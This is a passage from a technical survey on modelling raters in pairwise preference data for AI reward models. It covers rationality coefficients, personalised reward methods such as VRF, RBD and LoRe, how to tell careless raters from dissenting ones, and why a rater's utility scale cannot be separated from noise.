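With probability q_k the rater judges the items, and otherwise reacts only to features that should not matter, such as the position on the screen or the background design. For each feature, x_ij is 1 if only item i has it, −1 if only item j has it, and 0 otherwise. The vector r_k holds the rater's sensitivity to each feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature's value by its sensitivity and summing the results.

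This differs from a position offset inside the log-odds because Factor-BT combines a personal bias with a form of lapse. For example, a rater with q_k = 0.8 and a sensitivity of 2 to the item on the left picks the left item 58 percent of the time when the items are equally good. An ordinary offset of 0.31 would produce the same rate. But if the left item is worse by 4, the rater with the ordinary offset picks it 2 percent of the time, and the Factor-BT rater picks it 19 percent of the time.

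Bugakova and colleagues tested the model on the reading-difficulty data after adding artificial workers who always called the first passage harder. Factor-BT was the only method whose accuracy held up even when there were as many artificial workers as real ones. It was also the most accurate before any were added, which suggests that some real workers favoured one position too.

In another test, 194 workers on a crowdsourcing platform owned by the search company Yandex compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth page for the same query. The pages carried no company names, but workers could guess the search engine from its fonts and layout, and they tended to favour Yandex. When the researchers added spammers who always chose the left side, only Factor-BT and plain Bradley-Terry kept ranking Google's first page higher. In a second dataset, half of the added spammers always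 chose the left side and half always chose Yandex. Crowd-BT was more stable than Factor-BT on this dataset, and Bugakova and colleagues do not explain why.

### Weights on attributes and dimensions of taste

A rater may care about many features at once. If x_ia is the amount of attribute a in item i, and w_ka is the weight that rater k puts on it, the rater's utility is

u_ki = w_k1 x_i1 + w_k2 x_i2 + … + w_kD x_iD

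Suppose answer A scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, while answer B scores 1 for accuracy and 2 for brevity. A rater who weights accuracy at 1 and brevity at 0.25 values A at 2 and B at 1.5, and picks A 62 percent of the time. A rater who weights accuracy at 0.5 and brevity at 1 values A at 1 and B at 2.5, and picks A 18 percent of the time.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates such weights for attributes that developers have defined in advance, such as standard quality measures for summaries of radiology reports. It then uses the weights as proportions for blending models that each specialise in one attribute. A comparison carries information about a weight only if the two items differ on that attribute. For example, if a user has only compared equally brief answers, even a large number of comparisons won't show how much that user values brevity.

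Attribute weights miss any taste that the attributes do not capture. The most flexible alternative is to give each rater a separate value for every item. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) does this with Bradley-Terry values for users who compare language models. These values can fit any ranking, but a user's answers about one model cannot be used to estimate the value of a model that the user has never seen. If a user has picked one model over another every time, and has compared them with nothing else, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap between them is infinite. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, fit a separate reward function for each simulated user of a robot. These functions generalise to new movements, but each is fitted only to its own user's data.

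Low-rank models learn a few dimensions of taste from everyone's answers and give each rater a weight on each dimension. With 1,000 raters and 200 items, a separate utility for each rater and item would require 200,000 values, while a model with five shared dimensions uses 5,000 weights for the raters and 1,000 positions for the items. The coefficient-only model that Shejole and colleagues fit with BoRaEM is the special case with one dimension, in which a rater's single weight is β_k.

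### Borrowing from other raters

Even five weights are hard to estimate from ten answers. A hierarchical model helps by using the population distribution as a prior for each rater.

Suppose raters' offsets for longer answers average 0.2, with a variance of 0.25. A new rater compares ten pairs that are equally good apart from length, and picks the longer answer eight times. Taken alone, these answers suggest an offset of ln(8/2) = 1.39, or an 80 percent chance of picking the longer answer. With a normal prior, the most probable offset b solves

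8 − 10σ(b) = (b − 0.2)/0.25

The left side is the pull of the rater's choices, measured as the number of times the rater picked the longer answer minus the number expected. The right side is the pull of the prior toward the population mean. The two sides are equal at b = 0.59, which corresponds to a 64 percent chance of picking the longer answer. If the rater had picked the longer answer 80 times out of 100, the estimate would be 1.16, or 76 percent.

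The prior can also include correlations between tastes. Suppose raters who like short answers tend to dislike bullet points, with a correlation of 0.6 and the same spread for both tastes. If the model estimates that a rater's taste for short answers is 1 above average, it will also estimate that the rater's dislike of bullet points is 0.6 above average, even if none of the ten comparisons involved bullet points.

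The estimates for one rater draw on other raters' answers only if those answers shape the prior. Shen and colleagues use the same prior for every user, centred on equal weights, but they choose it before seeing any feedback, so it stabilises the estimates without passing information between users. In simulations that followed the model's assumptions, the model's 90 percent intervals contained the true weights, divided by the user's temperature, 88.9 percent of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2 percent after 25. The model's uncertainty estimates are therefore reasonably accurate after ten comparisons, though the intervals may still be wide.

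### How personalised reward models learn a rater's tastes

Current reward models for chatbots apply these ideas to text. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) train a network to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers, the reward features. A rater's reward is a weighted sum of these features. The network learns the features from all raters together. For a new rater, the model keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights, using a small logistic regression.

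Barreto and colleagues also analyse how to divide a budget between raters and answers. Suppose m raters give n answers each. The main term in their bound on the gap between training error and error across the whole population is proportional to

√[(A/n + B)/m]

A is the variance of the error within a rater's answers, and B is the variance of the average error between raters. Collecting more answers from each rater reduces only A/n, so the bound never reaches zero with a fixed group of raters. If A and B are equal, 1,000 raters with one answer each give a bound 2.3 times smaller than 100 raters with ten answers each.

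In the BARP simulations, by contrast, having fewer raters who each made more comparisons worked slightly better. BARP estimates the offsets of the raters it has, whereas Barreto and colleagues aim to predict the preferences of people who have never rated anything. Their bound does not imply that one answer is enough to estimate a person's weights.

Another approach infers a rater's tastes with a network instead of fitting them. Poddar and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as variational preference learning (VPL), in which the network reads a few of the rater's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden taste vector. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine this idea with shared dimensions of taste. Their method, VRF, works as follows:

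1. For each of the rater's example comparisons, a network outputs a normal distribution over places in a space of tastes.
2. VRF multiplies these distributions together, so that more certain ones count for more. If two comparisons suggest positions 0 and 1 with variances of 1 and 0.25, the combined position is 0.8 with a variance of 0.2.
3. It measures the distance from the rater's distribution to several shared ones, each of which represents a style of preference. Nearer styles get larger weights, and the weights sum to 1.
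4. The rater's reward is the weighted average of the rewards that the styles give.

During training, VRF also regularises each rater's distribution toward the mixture of shared styles. The mixture is a hierarchical prior, because all raters' answers help shape the styles.

Lee and colleagues compared VRF with VPL and with LoRe, a low-rank reward model that Bose and colleagues published in 2025. LoRe fits each rater's weights separately, and the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. The table shows the percentage of held-out comparisons that each method predicted correctly, averaged over familiar and new users.

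| Method | Simulated users with very diverse tastes | Real users, Reddit summaries | Real users, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

VRF beats the pooled model by 4.9 points on simulated users and by about 2 points on real ones, while VPL does worse than the pooled model on all three datasets. VRF also changes other parts of the training, so its better score does not prove that the personal weights caused the improvement.

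Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested the effect of personal weights. Their method, RBD, splits each rater's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, with a penalty on large deviations. On 200 users of the Community Alignment dataset, who had a median of 225 comparisons each, RBD predicted 67 percent of held-out choices, against 64 percent for the pretrained reward model it started from. Setting every deviation to zero after training changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, personal weights never did better than the population average, and with five comparisons they did 1.2 points worse.

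The method can find strong tastes. On simulated users with conflicting preferences, personal directions predicted 91 percent of choices, compared with 52 percent for one shared direction. When the researchers planted opposing tastes in PRISM's real responses, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. However, real people's tastes may be weaker, or the model's representation of the text may not capture them.

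Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in LoRe's published code. The code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the pretrained reward model's.

### The length of a rater's vector

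Most of these models have no rationality coefficient for each rater, but their weights can do the same work. Let ℓ_k be the length of rater k's weight vector, and let v_k be the vector of length 1 that points the same way. Then

log-odds_k(i over j) = ℓ_k [v_k · (x_i − x_j)]

The length of the weight vector multiplies every utility difference, just as β_k does. The rater with weights of 1 and 0.25 in the earlier example picks answer A 62 percent of the time. Doubling both weights raises this to 73 percent, and dividing them by ten lowers it to 51 percent. Neither change affects how the rater ranks all possible answers. A model with one noise level for everyone can therefore fit a careless rater with a short vector.

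| Model | Separate β for each rater? | What shrinks a rater's utility gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward features | No | Smaller weights |
| RBD | No | A deviation that cancels the population average |
| LoRe | No | Weights spread over opposing directions |
| VRF | No | Weights spread over styles that disagree about the pair |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, as a temperature | A higher temperature |

In RBD with one dimension, a rater's total weight is a single number that can be positive or negative, which makes it identical to β_k. It was negative in 13 of 1,000 fits on Community Alignment. The penalty on deviations, however, makes it hard to represent a rater who answers at random, because that rater needs weights of zero and so a deviation as large as the population average.

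LoRe's rule that the weights sum to 1 does not fix the size of the utility gaps. If two of its directions are exact opposites, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to give 0.8 times the first direction, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.2 times it. Two raters with these weights have the same tastes but differ fourfold in effective β.

VRF also has a mechanism that resembles a temperature. It divides the average utility gap by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² measures how much the styles disagree about the pair. If one style favours a response by 4 and another opposes it by 2, a rater who weights them equally has an average gap of 1 and an s² of 9, so the divisor lowers the predicted probability that the rater prefers the response from 73 to 62 percent. If both styles favoured the response by 1, the probability would stay at 73 percent. The divisor therefore changes from pair to pair, whereas β_k is the same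 for all of a rater's answers. When Lee and colleagues removed the divisor from training, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8 to 58.2 percent, below that of the pooled model.

### Bias, expertise or taste

BARP's offsets and the weights in personalised reward models are both utility deviations, but Ferrara and colleagues call them bias and Barreto and colleagues call them preferences. After fitting, a system uses the consensus utility if it treats the deviations as bias, and the rater's own utility if it treats them as preferences. Suppose the consensus favours a short answer over a long one by 0.2, and rater k adds 0.5 to long answers. Rater k then favours the long answer by 0.3, but the system will choose it for k only if it treats the 0.5 as a preference.

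| Reading of the 0.5 | Utility to use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | μ | Everyone gets the short answer |
| Taste | μ + δ_k for rater k | Rater k gets the long answer |
| Expertise | μ + δ_k for everyone | Everyone gets the long answer |

The three readings predict the same comparisons, so collecting more comparisons cannot show which is right. The modeller has to decide whether a correct utility exists and, if it does, whose utility is closest to it.

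The case for treating a rater's parameter as a bias is strongest when the question has an answer that does not depend on the rater. The people in the IMDB-WIKI-SbS photographs have known ages, so a worker who consistently sees men as older is wrong about some of them. A position offset is a bias even without a known answer, because the rater values the same text differently depending on where it appears, and nobody would want a system to copy that difference. Treating the parameter as a bias also makes sense for judgements that affect other people. Ferrara and colleagues apply BARP to law school admissions, where an evaluator's preference for one group would be objectionable even if it were sincere and consistent.

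Treating a deviation as expertise makes sense when a correct answer exists but most raters do not know it. The consensus utility is a kind of average, so it includes any error that most raters share, and the few who avoid the error appear to deviate. One PRISM question, for example, is about the president of South Africa. If most raters did not know that Jacob Zuma had left office, they might prefer the short reply that named him, and better-informed raters would deviate toward the other reply. Treating that deviation as bias would discard the only informed answers, and treating it as taste would give the right name only to users who already knew it.

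Interpreting differences between raters as taste is most convincing when the raters will also use the result. Barreto and colleagues imagine a subjective question on which 51 percent of users prefer one response and 49 percent the other. A system that must give everyone the same response can satisfy at most 51 percent, while one that knows each user's preference can satisfy them all. A modeller would need some reason beyond their being a slight minority to call the 49 percent biased.

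The instructions given to raters are often a better guide than the fitted numbers to whether δ_ki reflects a taste or a bias. A rater asked which face is older, or which search page is more relevant, is trying to meet an external standard, but a rater asked which reply they prefer may not be. Many chatbot comparisons involve both kinds of judgment. A rater may enjoy long answers and also wrongly take length as a sign of accuracy, in which case δ_ki is the sum of a taste and a bias.

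## Telling a careless rater from one with different tastes

A rater who often departs from the consensus may just be answering carelessly. Whether the departures reflect bias, expertise or taste is only a question if they aren't due to carelessness. A model with only one kind of per-rater parameter has to use it both for careless raters and for raters who really do judge differently.

Suppose items A, B and C have consensus utilities of 1, 0 and −1. A careless rater picks at random. A dissenting rater has a β of 1 and utilities of 1, −2 and 1, perhaps because B is the only long answer and this rater dislikes long answers. The dissenter picks either A or C over B 95 percent of the time, and is indifferent between A and C.

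The coefficient-only model gives both raters a β of 0. At β = 0 every p is 0.5, so if the dissenter answers each pair equally often, the three pairs make these average contributions to the slope Σ(y − p)d, where d is the consensus gap:

- A against B: (0.95 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.45
- B against C: (0.05 − 0.5) × 1 = −0.45
- A against C: (0.5 − 0.5) × 2 = 0

The dissenter's three terms sum to 0, so the best-fitting β is 0. For the careless rater, each of the three terms averages 0. The model therefore gives no weight to the dissenter's answers or the random ones.

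The two raters nevertheless behave very differently. The table also includes an ordinary rater, who has the consensus utilities and a β of 1.

| | Careless | Dissenting | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A over B | 50% | 95% | 73% |
| Picks C over B | 50% | 95% | 27% |
| Picks A over C | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Gives the same answer twice, A against B | 50% | 91% | 61% |
| Gives the same answer twice, A against C | 50% | 50% | 79% |
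| Answers to the three pairs form a cycle | 25% | 4.5% | 13% |

### Agreement with oneself

A rater who picks an item with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the dissenter choosing between A and B, this is 0.953² + 0.047² = 0.91. If each rater answers ten pairs like this one twice, the dissenter has a 95 percent chance of repeating at least eight answers, and the careless rater has a 5 percent chance.

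Repeated questions also distinguish the versions of the earlier example, in which 60 percent of all answers favour A. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater contradicts themselves, equals half the variance of the raters' long-run averages. Two different raters disagree 48 percent of the time in every version. Raters contradict themselves 48 percent of the time if all are unsure, never if all are certain, and 40 percent of the time if one in five always picks A and the rest flip a coin.

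This test does not depend on any model of utilities, but it assumes that the first answer doesn't affect the second. Raters who remember their first choice may repeat it for that reason alone, so researchers should leave time between the two questions. They should also swap the items' positions, because a rater who always clicks on the left will repeat every answer if the layout stays the same and reverse every answer if the items change sides.

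Self-agreement depends only on how far p is from 50 percent, so it cannot reveal a rater's tastes or distinguish strong preferences from a high β. A rater with the consensus utilities and a β of 3 would also repeat the A-B answer 91 percent of the time.

Few preference datasets ask the same person the same thing twice, so there is little evidence of how consistent people are. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-repeats in two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, they examined 281 cases where one person had rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The ratings were within 15 points of each other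 in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another version of the same request.

These figures do not measure how often people would make the same choice if they repeated a comparison. Someone who scored every item 20 points lower on the second day would still choose the same item in each comparison.

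### Few preference cycles

A rater whose answers closely follow one set of utilities will rarely form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. There are eight ways to answer the three comparisons, and two of them are cycles, so random answers form a cycle 25 percent of the time. A cycle requires choosing each item once, and the dissenter rarely chooses B, so the dissenter's cycle rate is 4.5 percent, compared with 13 percent for the ordinary rater. A low cycle rate is therefore evidence of consistent preferences but not of agreement with the majority.

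Counting cycles does not require asking any question twice, so raters' memory of earlier answers is less of a problem. But a rater has to compare all three pairs in a triple, which seldom happens by chance. If raters each compare 50 random pairs from a set of 200 items, only about one in fifty will complete even one triple. Researchers therefore have to plan the triples in advance, unless they use AI judges, which can compare every pair cheaply. Qian and colleagues counted cycles for AI judges.

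Even a careful rater can produce cycles. Suppose a rater picks the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the shorter answer otherwise. If C is slightly more accurate than B, B is slightly more accurate than A, and the more accurate answers are longer, this rater may pick A over B and B over C for brevity, but C over A for accuracy. A careful rater who follows this rule would repeat the cycle every time. Frequent cycles together with high self-agreement therefore suggest stable preferences that no single set of utilities can describe.

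### A stable direction other than the consensus

To find out what a rater prefers, we can compare the rater's log-odds with those of the consensus:

| Pair | Consensus | Dissenting rater | Careless rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B over C | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| A over C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A rationality coefficient multiplies the whole consensus column by one number, so it cannot produce both 3 and −3. The dissenter's fitted β depends on which questions they answered. It would be 3 if fitted to only the A-B answers, −3 if fitted to only the B-C answers, and 0 if fitted to equal numbers of answers on all three pairs. The careless rater's β would be close to 0 in every case, given enough answers. If a rater's coefficient changes greatly from one group of items to another, the rater probably has different tastes, although expertise in only some areas could have the same effect.

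Researchers can check whether a rater has different tastes by fitting utilities to some of the rater's choices and predicting the rest. If the fit recovers the dissenter's true utilities, it will predict 80 percent of the remaining choices correctly, but no fit can predict more than 50 percent of a careless rater's choices on average. If the dissenter dislikes long answers, the fitted dislike should also predict the dissenter's choices between new items.

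From the dissenter's choices between A and C alone, we could not tell this rater from a careless one. Both pick A half the time and repeat their answer half the time. A developer might well use this pair to screen out careless raters, because it has the largest consensus gap. Suppose the developer asks ten questions like this one and requires at least eight answers that match the consensus. An ordinary rater passes 89 percent of the time, while the careless rater and the dissenter each pass 5 percent. A better screening question has an answer that does not depend on taste, such as which of two replies is in the language the user asked for.

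### Carelessness mistaken for taste

A model with utility deviations but no rationality coefficients makes the opposite mistake. Given enough answers, it assigns the random rater equal utilities for A, B and C, as if the rater liked them all equally. It assigns a rater with the consensus utilities and a β of 0.2 utilities of 0.2, 0 and −0.2, as if the rater had the consensus preferences but held them weakly. These utilities give the correct probability of each answer but misdescribe what the raters want.

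The mistake is worse when there are few answers. Suppose the careless rater answers each of the three pairs once. The answers will form a consistent ranking 75 percent of the time, and five of the six possible rankings differ from the consensus. The model will therefore fit the rater as a dissenter in five cases out of eight, and the maximum-likelihood estimates of the utility gaps will be infinite. A prior only reduces the problem. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1 on each utility, the model still assigns a 77 percent probability to the rater picking the top-ranked item over the bottom one, when the true figure is 50 percent. Such overfitting may explain why personal weights based on five comparisons did worse than the population average in the tests by Eldagla and colleagues.

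More answers help because the evidence for a real taste accumulates. Each round in which the dissenter answers all three pairs adds on average 1.0 to the log-likelihood advantage of their true utilities over a model of random choice. Utilities fitted to a careless rater's answers also gain about 1 in total by matching chance patterns, but that total doesn't grow with more answers. After ten rounds the dissenter's gain is about 10, so the two raters are easy to tell apart. The gain from chance patterns is roughly half a unit for each free utility, so with 200 items it is about 100, and separating real tastes from chance takes far more answers.

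Economists have found the same confusion in research on attitudes to risk. Earlier experiments had suggested that people with higher cognitive ability are less averse to risk. Such experiments often ask people to choose between a safer and a riskier lottery on each row of a list, and count the safe choices. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, tested whether random answers could explain the earlier results.

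Suppose an attentive person would choose the safe lottery on three of a list's ten rows. Someone with the same attitude to risk who guesses on 40 percent of the rows will choose it 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 times on average, and will look more risk-averse. On a list where the attentive person would choose it seven times, the guesser will choose it 6.2 times on average and look less risk-averse.

Andersson and colleagues gave a large sample of the Danish population tasks that differed in this way. Risk aversion was negatively correlated with cognitive ability in one kind of task and positively correlated in the other, so at least one of the correlations could not reflect a general attitude to risk. In the working-paper version, Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013) also fitted a model in which some people could answer more randomly than others, and found no significant relation between risk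 aversion and cognitive ability. They concluded that cognitive ability is related to how randomly people choose, not to how much risk they want.

The same thing could happen with groups of raters. Suppose all raters would choose short answers 80 percent of the time when paying attention, but one group guesses on 40 percent of questions. That group will choose short answers 68 percent of the time, which lowers the log-odds from 1.39 to 0.75. A utilities-only model will estimate the group's preference for brevity as about half as strong as the other raters'.

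A similar effect may explain a result from PluriHarms, where the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that inconsistency leans toward permissive judgements rather than being symmetric noise. However, random ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50, so if attentive people rate most of the prompts above 50, careless raters will look permissive. A person who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 also has little room to be inconsistent. The result does not show whether removing inconsistent raters corrects an error or excludes people who really are more permissive.

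### Raters without a settled preference

Some raters pay attention but have no preference to report. Survey researchers call their answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. People with no preference may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

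Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including a person who scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They described another 14 as preferences people had constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like mistakes, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

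The counts depend on how the researchers judged the content. They classified an inconsistency as a non-attitude when the exchange gave no plausible basis for a preference, which helps explain why all the inconsistent scores for generic exchanges fell into this category. They also report that people who passed attention checks still gave inconsistent scores, which suggests that carelessness was not the only cause.

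Checking which of a rater's answers seem random helps to separate these cases. A careless rater answers randomly on every topic, a rater without settled preferences does so only on certain topics, and a rater with different tastes does so only between items they value equally. A single β averages over topics, so it will understate how reliable a person is on the topics they care about. Removing that person from the dataset would also discard their reliable answers.

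Repeated questions cannot distinguish a careless rater from one who has no preference on a topic, because both agree with themselves 50 percent of the time. Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting raters say that they have no preference. Repeated questions identify a population split into two camps, each sure of its preference, and a "no preference" option identifies one whose members answer at random because they must choose. In simulations, they needed both kinds of data to reliably tell these two populations from each other and from one whose members are all unsure. Their simulated raters always used the option honestly, but a careless person might click it to save effort or never notice it.

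### Opposite tastes and sabotage

A rater whose utilities are the exact opposite of the consensus is a special case. If r is the vector of consensus utilities, then

−1 × (r_i − r_j) = (−r_i) − (−r_j)

The left side describes a rater with β = −1 who has the consensus utilities but answers in reverse, and the right side describes a rater with β = 1 who has the opposite tastes and answers sincerely. Both descriptions predict the same answers to every question, so no number of comparisons, repeats or cycles can distinguish them.

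This rater's utilities for A, B and C are −1, 0 and 1. The table shows how different models fit this rater alongside the raters from the main example.

| Model | Careless rater | Dissenting rater | Rater with opposite tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of 0 or more | β = 0 | β = 0 | β = 0 |
| Coefficient of either sign | β = 0 | β = 0 | β = −1 |
| Utilities only | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −2, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

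A model that allows negative coefficients counts answers from a rater with opposite tastes as evidence for the majority's utilities. Suppose seven raters have the consensus utilities, three have the opposite ones, and all ten compare A with C equally often. The pooled model estimates a gap of 0.63 in favour of A, because the three partly cancel the seven. The model with signed coefficients estimates a gap of 2. If the coefficients are known, the three opposing raters' answers also make its standard error 16 percent smaller than it would be without them.

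This is the right result if the three raters share the majority's aims but answer in reverse. They may have misread the instructions and picked the worse item, or be saboteurs who know which item is better. It is also right when the question has a factual answer that the majority knows, such as which of two people is older. Hosseini and colleagues show that reversed answers can be useful in such cases. They trained a simulated walking robot using two accurate raters, two random ones and one reversed one. After 500 comparisons the robot scored 533, compared with 263 when a third random rater replaced the reversed one. The reversed rater did better than a random one in three of four such tests, but the advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

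The robot's task had a known true reward, so the reversed rater was wrong by definition. Many questions developers ask about chatbots have no such standard. If seven people prefer a formal tone and three prefer a casual one, nobody has made a mistake, and reversing the three raters' answers misrepresents what they want. Since the majority sets the direction, the same model would treat those who prefer a formal tone as adversarial if they were the minority.

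The range of questions can help separate the two interpretations. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions will choose the worse reply almost every time, even when it is gibberish. Someone who prefers a casual tone will reject the gibberish like everyone else and disagree with the majority only on tone. A coefficient near −1 therefore suggests reversed instructions or sabotage if it holds across many kinds of question, but not if the replies differ only in tone.

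Even with varied items, a careful saboteur can answer the easy questions honestly and lie only about the one that matters, and a sincere dissenter might disagree only on that same question. Raters may also be consistent but interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, since consistency checks cannot detect these differences in interpretation.

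### Why the data must show who answered

All of these tests require several answers that researchers can link to the same rater. Saravanan and colleagues credit Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, with showing that single anonymous comparisons cannot identify types of rater. Their proof uses a population in which half the raters have one set of tastes and half have the exact opposite. For any pair, if raters in one half pick the first item with probability p, those in the other half pick it with probability 1 − p, so the average is 50 percent whatever the tastes are.

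In the A, B, C example, half the raters might have utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and the other half −1, 0 and 1. The votes on every pair would then split evenly, just as they would if all the raters were careless.

Without information about the raters, it is also impossible in general to tell from comparisons which item has the higher average utility across raters. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, and trace simpler versions to a 2023 paper by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell and to later work by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang.

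Two linked answers from each rater are enough to estimate how much utility gaps vary across the population. Suppose half the raters are ordinary and half are dissenters, so the A-B gap is 1 for half of them and 3 for the others. If everyone answers the A-B question twice, 72.1 percent will pick A both times. A wins 84.2 percent of all answers, and the square of that is 70.9 percent. The difference, 0.0123 before rounding, is the variance of the raters' probabilities of picking A. Shirali and colleagues convert this into a variance of utility gaps by dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap. Here the slope is 0.105 and the result is 1.11, close to the true variance of 1.

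In practice, researchers train a network to predict pairs of answers from the same person, possibly to different questions. They then don't need to ask anyone the same question twice, provided the network generalises well enough to predict the two answers a person would give if they did.

Another solution is to offer three options at once. If each person in the population with opposite tastes picks a favourite from A, B and C, A and C each get 38 percent of the choices and B gets 24 percent. A careless population would give each item 33 percent. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and others, which shows that one such choice per person can identify the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that raters' utilities are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary enough, and that the options people see are unrelated to their tastes. *Learning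 Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a similar result for a different model, in which choices of the best of three options determine the averages and correlations of the utilities but pairwise choices do not.

Offering raters three options instead of two may bring only a small practical gain. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated two personality types with opposite tastes and a third unrelated type, with one answer per person. Adding the third option raised accuracy from 52 percent for one of the opposed types and 55 percent for the other to 58 percent for both. Models trained on a large dataset with the true types reached 76 and 77 percent.

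We can't identify careless raters just from how much a population varies. Each rater has to answer many different questions. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if utility is a weighted sum of D features, the rater's comparisons must differ from one another in at least D independent ways. With separate utilities for A, B and C, two pairs are enough in principle. If a rater's log-odds are 3 for A over B and −3 for B over C, they must be 0 for A over C. But estimating each of these log-odds takes many answers, and a modern reward model may have thousands of features.

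Raters also need some questions in common. Comparisons determine the ratios between coefficients if every rater can judge every pair, but Hosseini and colleagues prove that two weaker conditions are enough. The first is that the compared pairs connect all the items. The second is that a chain of shared questions about items of unequal utility links any two raters with nonzero coefficients. If two groups of raters see entirely different items, and the model has a separate utility for each item, we cannot tell from their answers which group is more careless.

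## Why the size of a rater's utilities cannot be separated from noise

Asking each rater many varied questions solves most of these problems, but not all. Write u_ki for rater k's own utility for item i, which is μ_i + δ_ki. The model with both kinds of parameter is then

log-odds_k(i over j) = β_k(u_ki − u_kj)

Take any positive number c, multiply all of rater k's utilities by c, and divide the rater's coefficient by c:

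(β_k/c)(c·u_ki − c·u_kj) = β_k(u_ki − u_kj)

Multiplying rater k's utilities by a positive constant c and dividing β_k by c leaves the log-odds the same for every pair of items, so β_k and the size of the rater's utilities are confounded. The consensus utilities and the other raters' parameters can stay the same, while rater k's deviations become cδ_ki + (c − 1)μ_i. Requiring the deviations for each item to average zero does not help, because a small shift in the consensus makes the averages zero again without changing any rater's own utilities.

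Comparisons therefore reveal the direction of a rater's taste but not its size. Suppose a careful rater with mild preferences has β = 4 and utilities of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for items A, B and C. A noisy rater with strong preferences has β = 0.5 and utilities of 4, 0 and −4. Both pick A over B 88 percent of the time, B over C 88 percent and A over C 98 percent. We can infer from their answers that each rater values the step from C to A twice as much as the step from B to A, but not that the second rater's preferences are eight times as strong as the first's.

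### More answers do not help

If a rater answers the A-B question n times, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of 1/√(np(1 − p)). With p = 0.88, this is 0.31 after 100 answers and 0.03 after 10,000. More answers give a more precise estimate of the product of β and the utility gap, which is about 2, but β = 4 with a gap of 0.5 still fits exactly as well as β = 0.5 with a gap of 4.

The Fisher information gives the same result. For β and the gap d, the information matrix from one answer has d² and β² on the diagonal and βd in the other two entries, all multiplied by p(1 − p). Its determinant is proportional to d²β² − (βd)², which is zero, so the parameters can move in some direction without changing the likelihood. Repeating the question n times multiplies every entry by n and leaves the determinant at zero. Questions about other items add new gaps, but multiplying every gap by the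 same factor c and dividing β by c still leaves the likelihood unchanged.

The tests for carelessness in the previous section can't separate these two raters either. Both repeat their A-B answer 79 percent of the time, and they form cycles equally often. Offering three options at once, which can help to identify types of rater, doesn't separate them, because the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βu) and so depends only on the product βu.

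### One free scale or one for each rater

The ambiguity is much smaller when all raters have the same utilities. Xu and colleagues proved that only one common scale is then free, so the ratio of two raters' β values is the same under any convention for setting that scale.

When each rater's utilities are free, each rater has a separate c. A model of 1,000 raters then has 1,000 arbitrary scales, and changing the convention that sets them can raise one rater's coefficient while lowering another's.

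### Conventions decide who looks rational

Suppose raters judge answers on accuracy and brevity. Fitting a weight for each attribute with β fixed at 1 gives rater 1 weights of 2 and 2, and rater 2 weights of 4 and 1. To report a rationality coefficient, the modeller has to choose a divisor for each rater's weights and call it β.

| Convention | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Higher β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to 1 | β = 4, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | β = 5, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Rater 2 |
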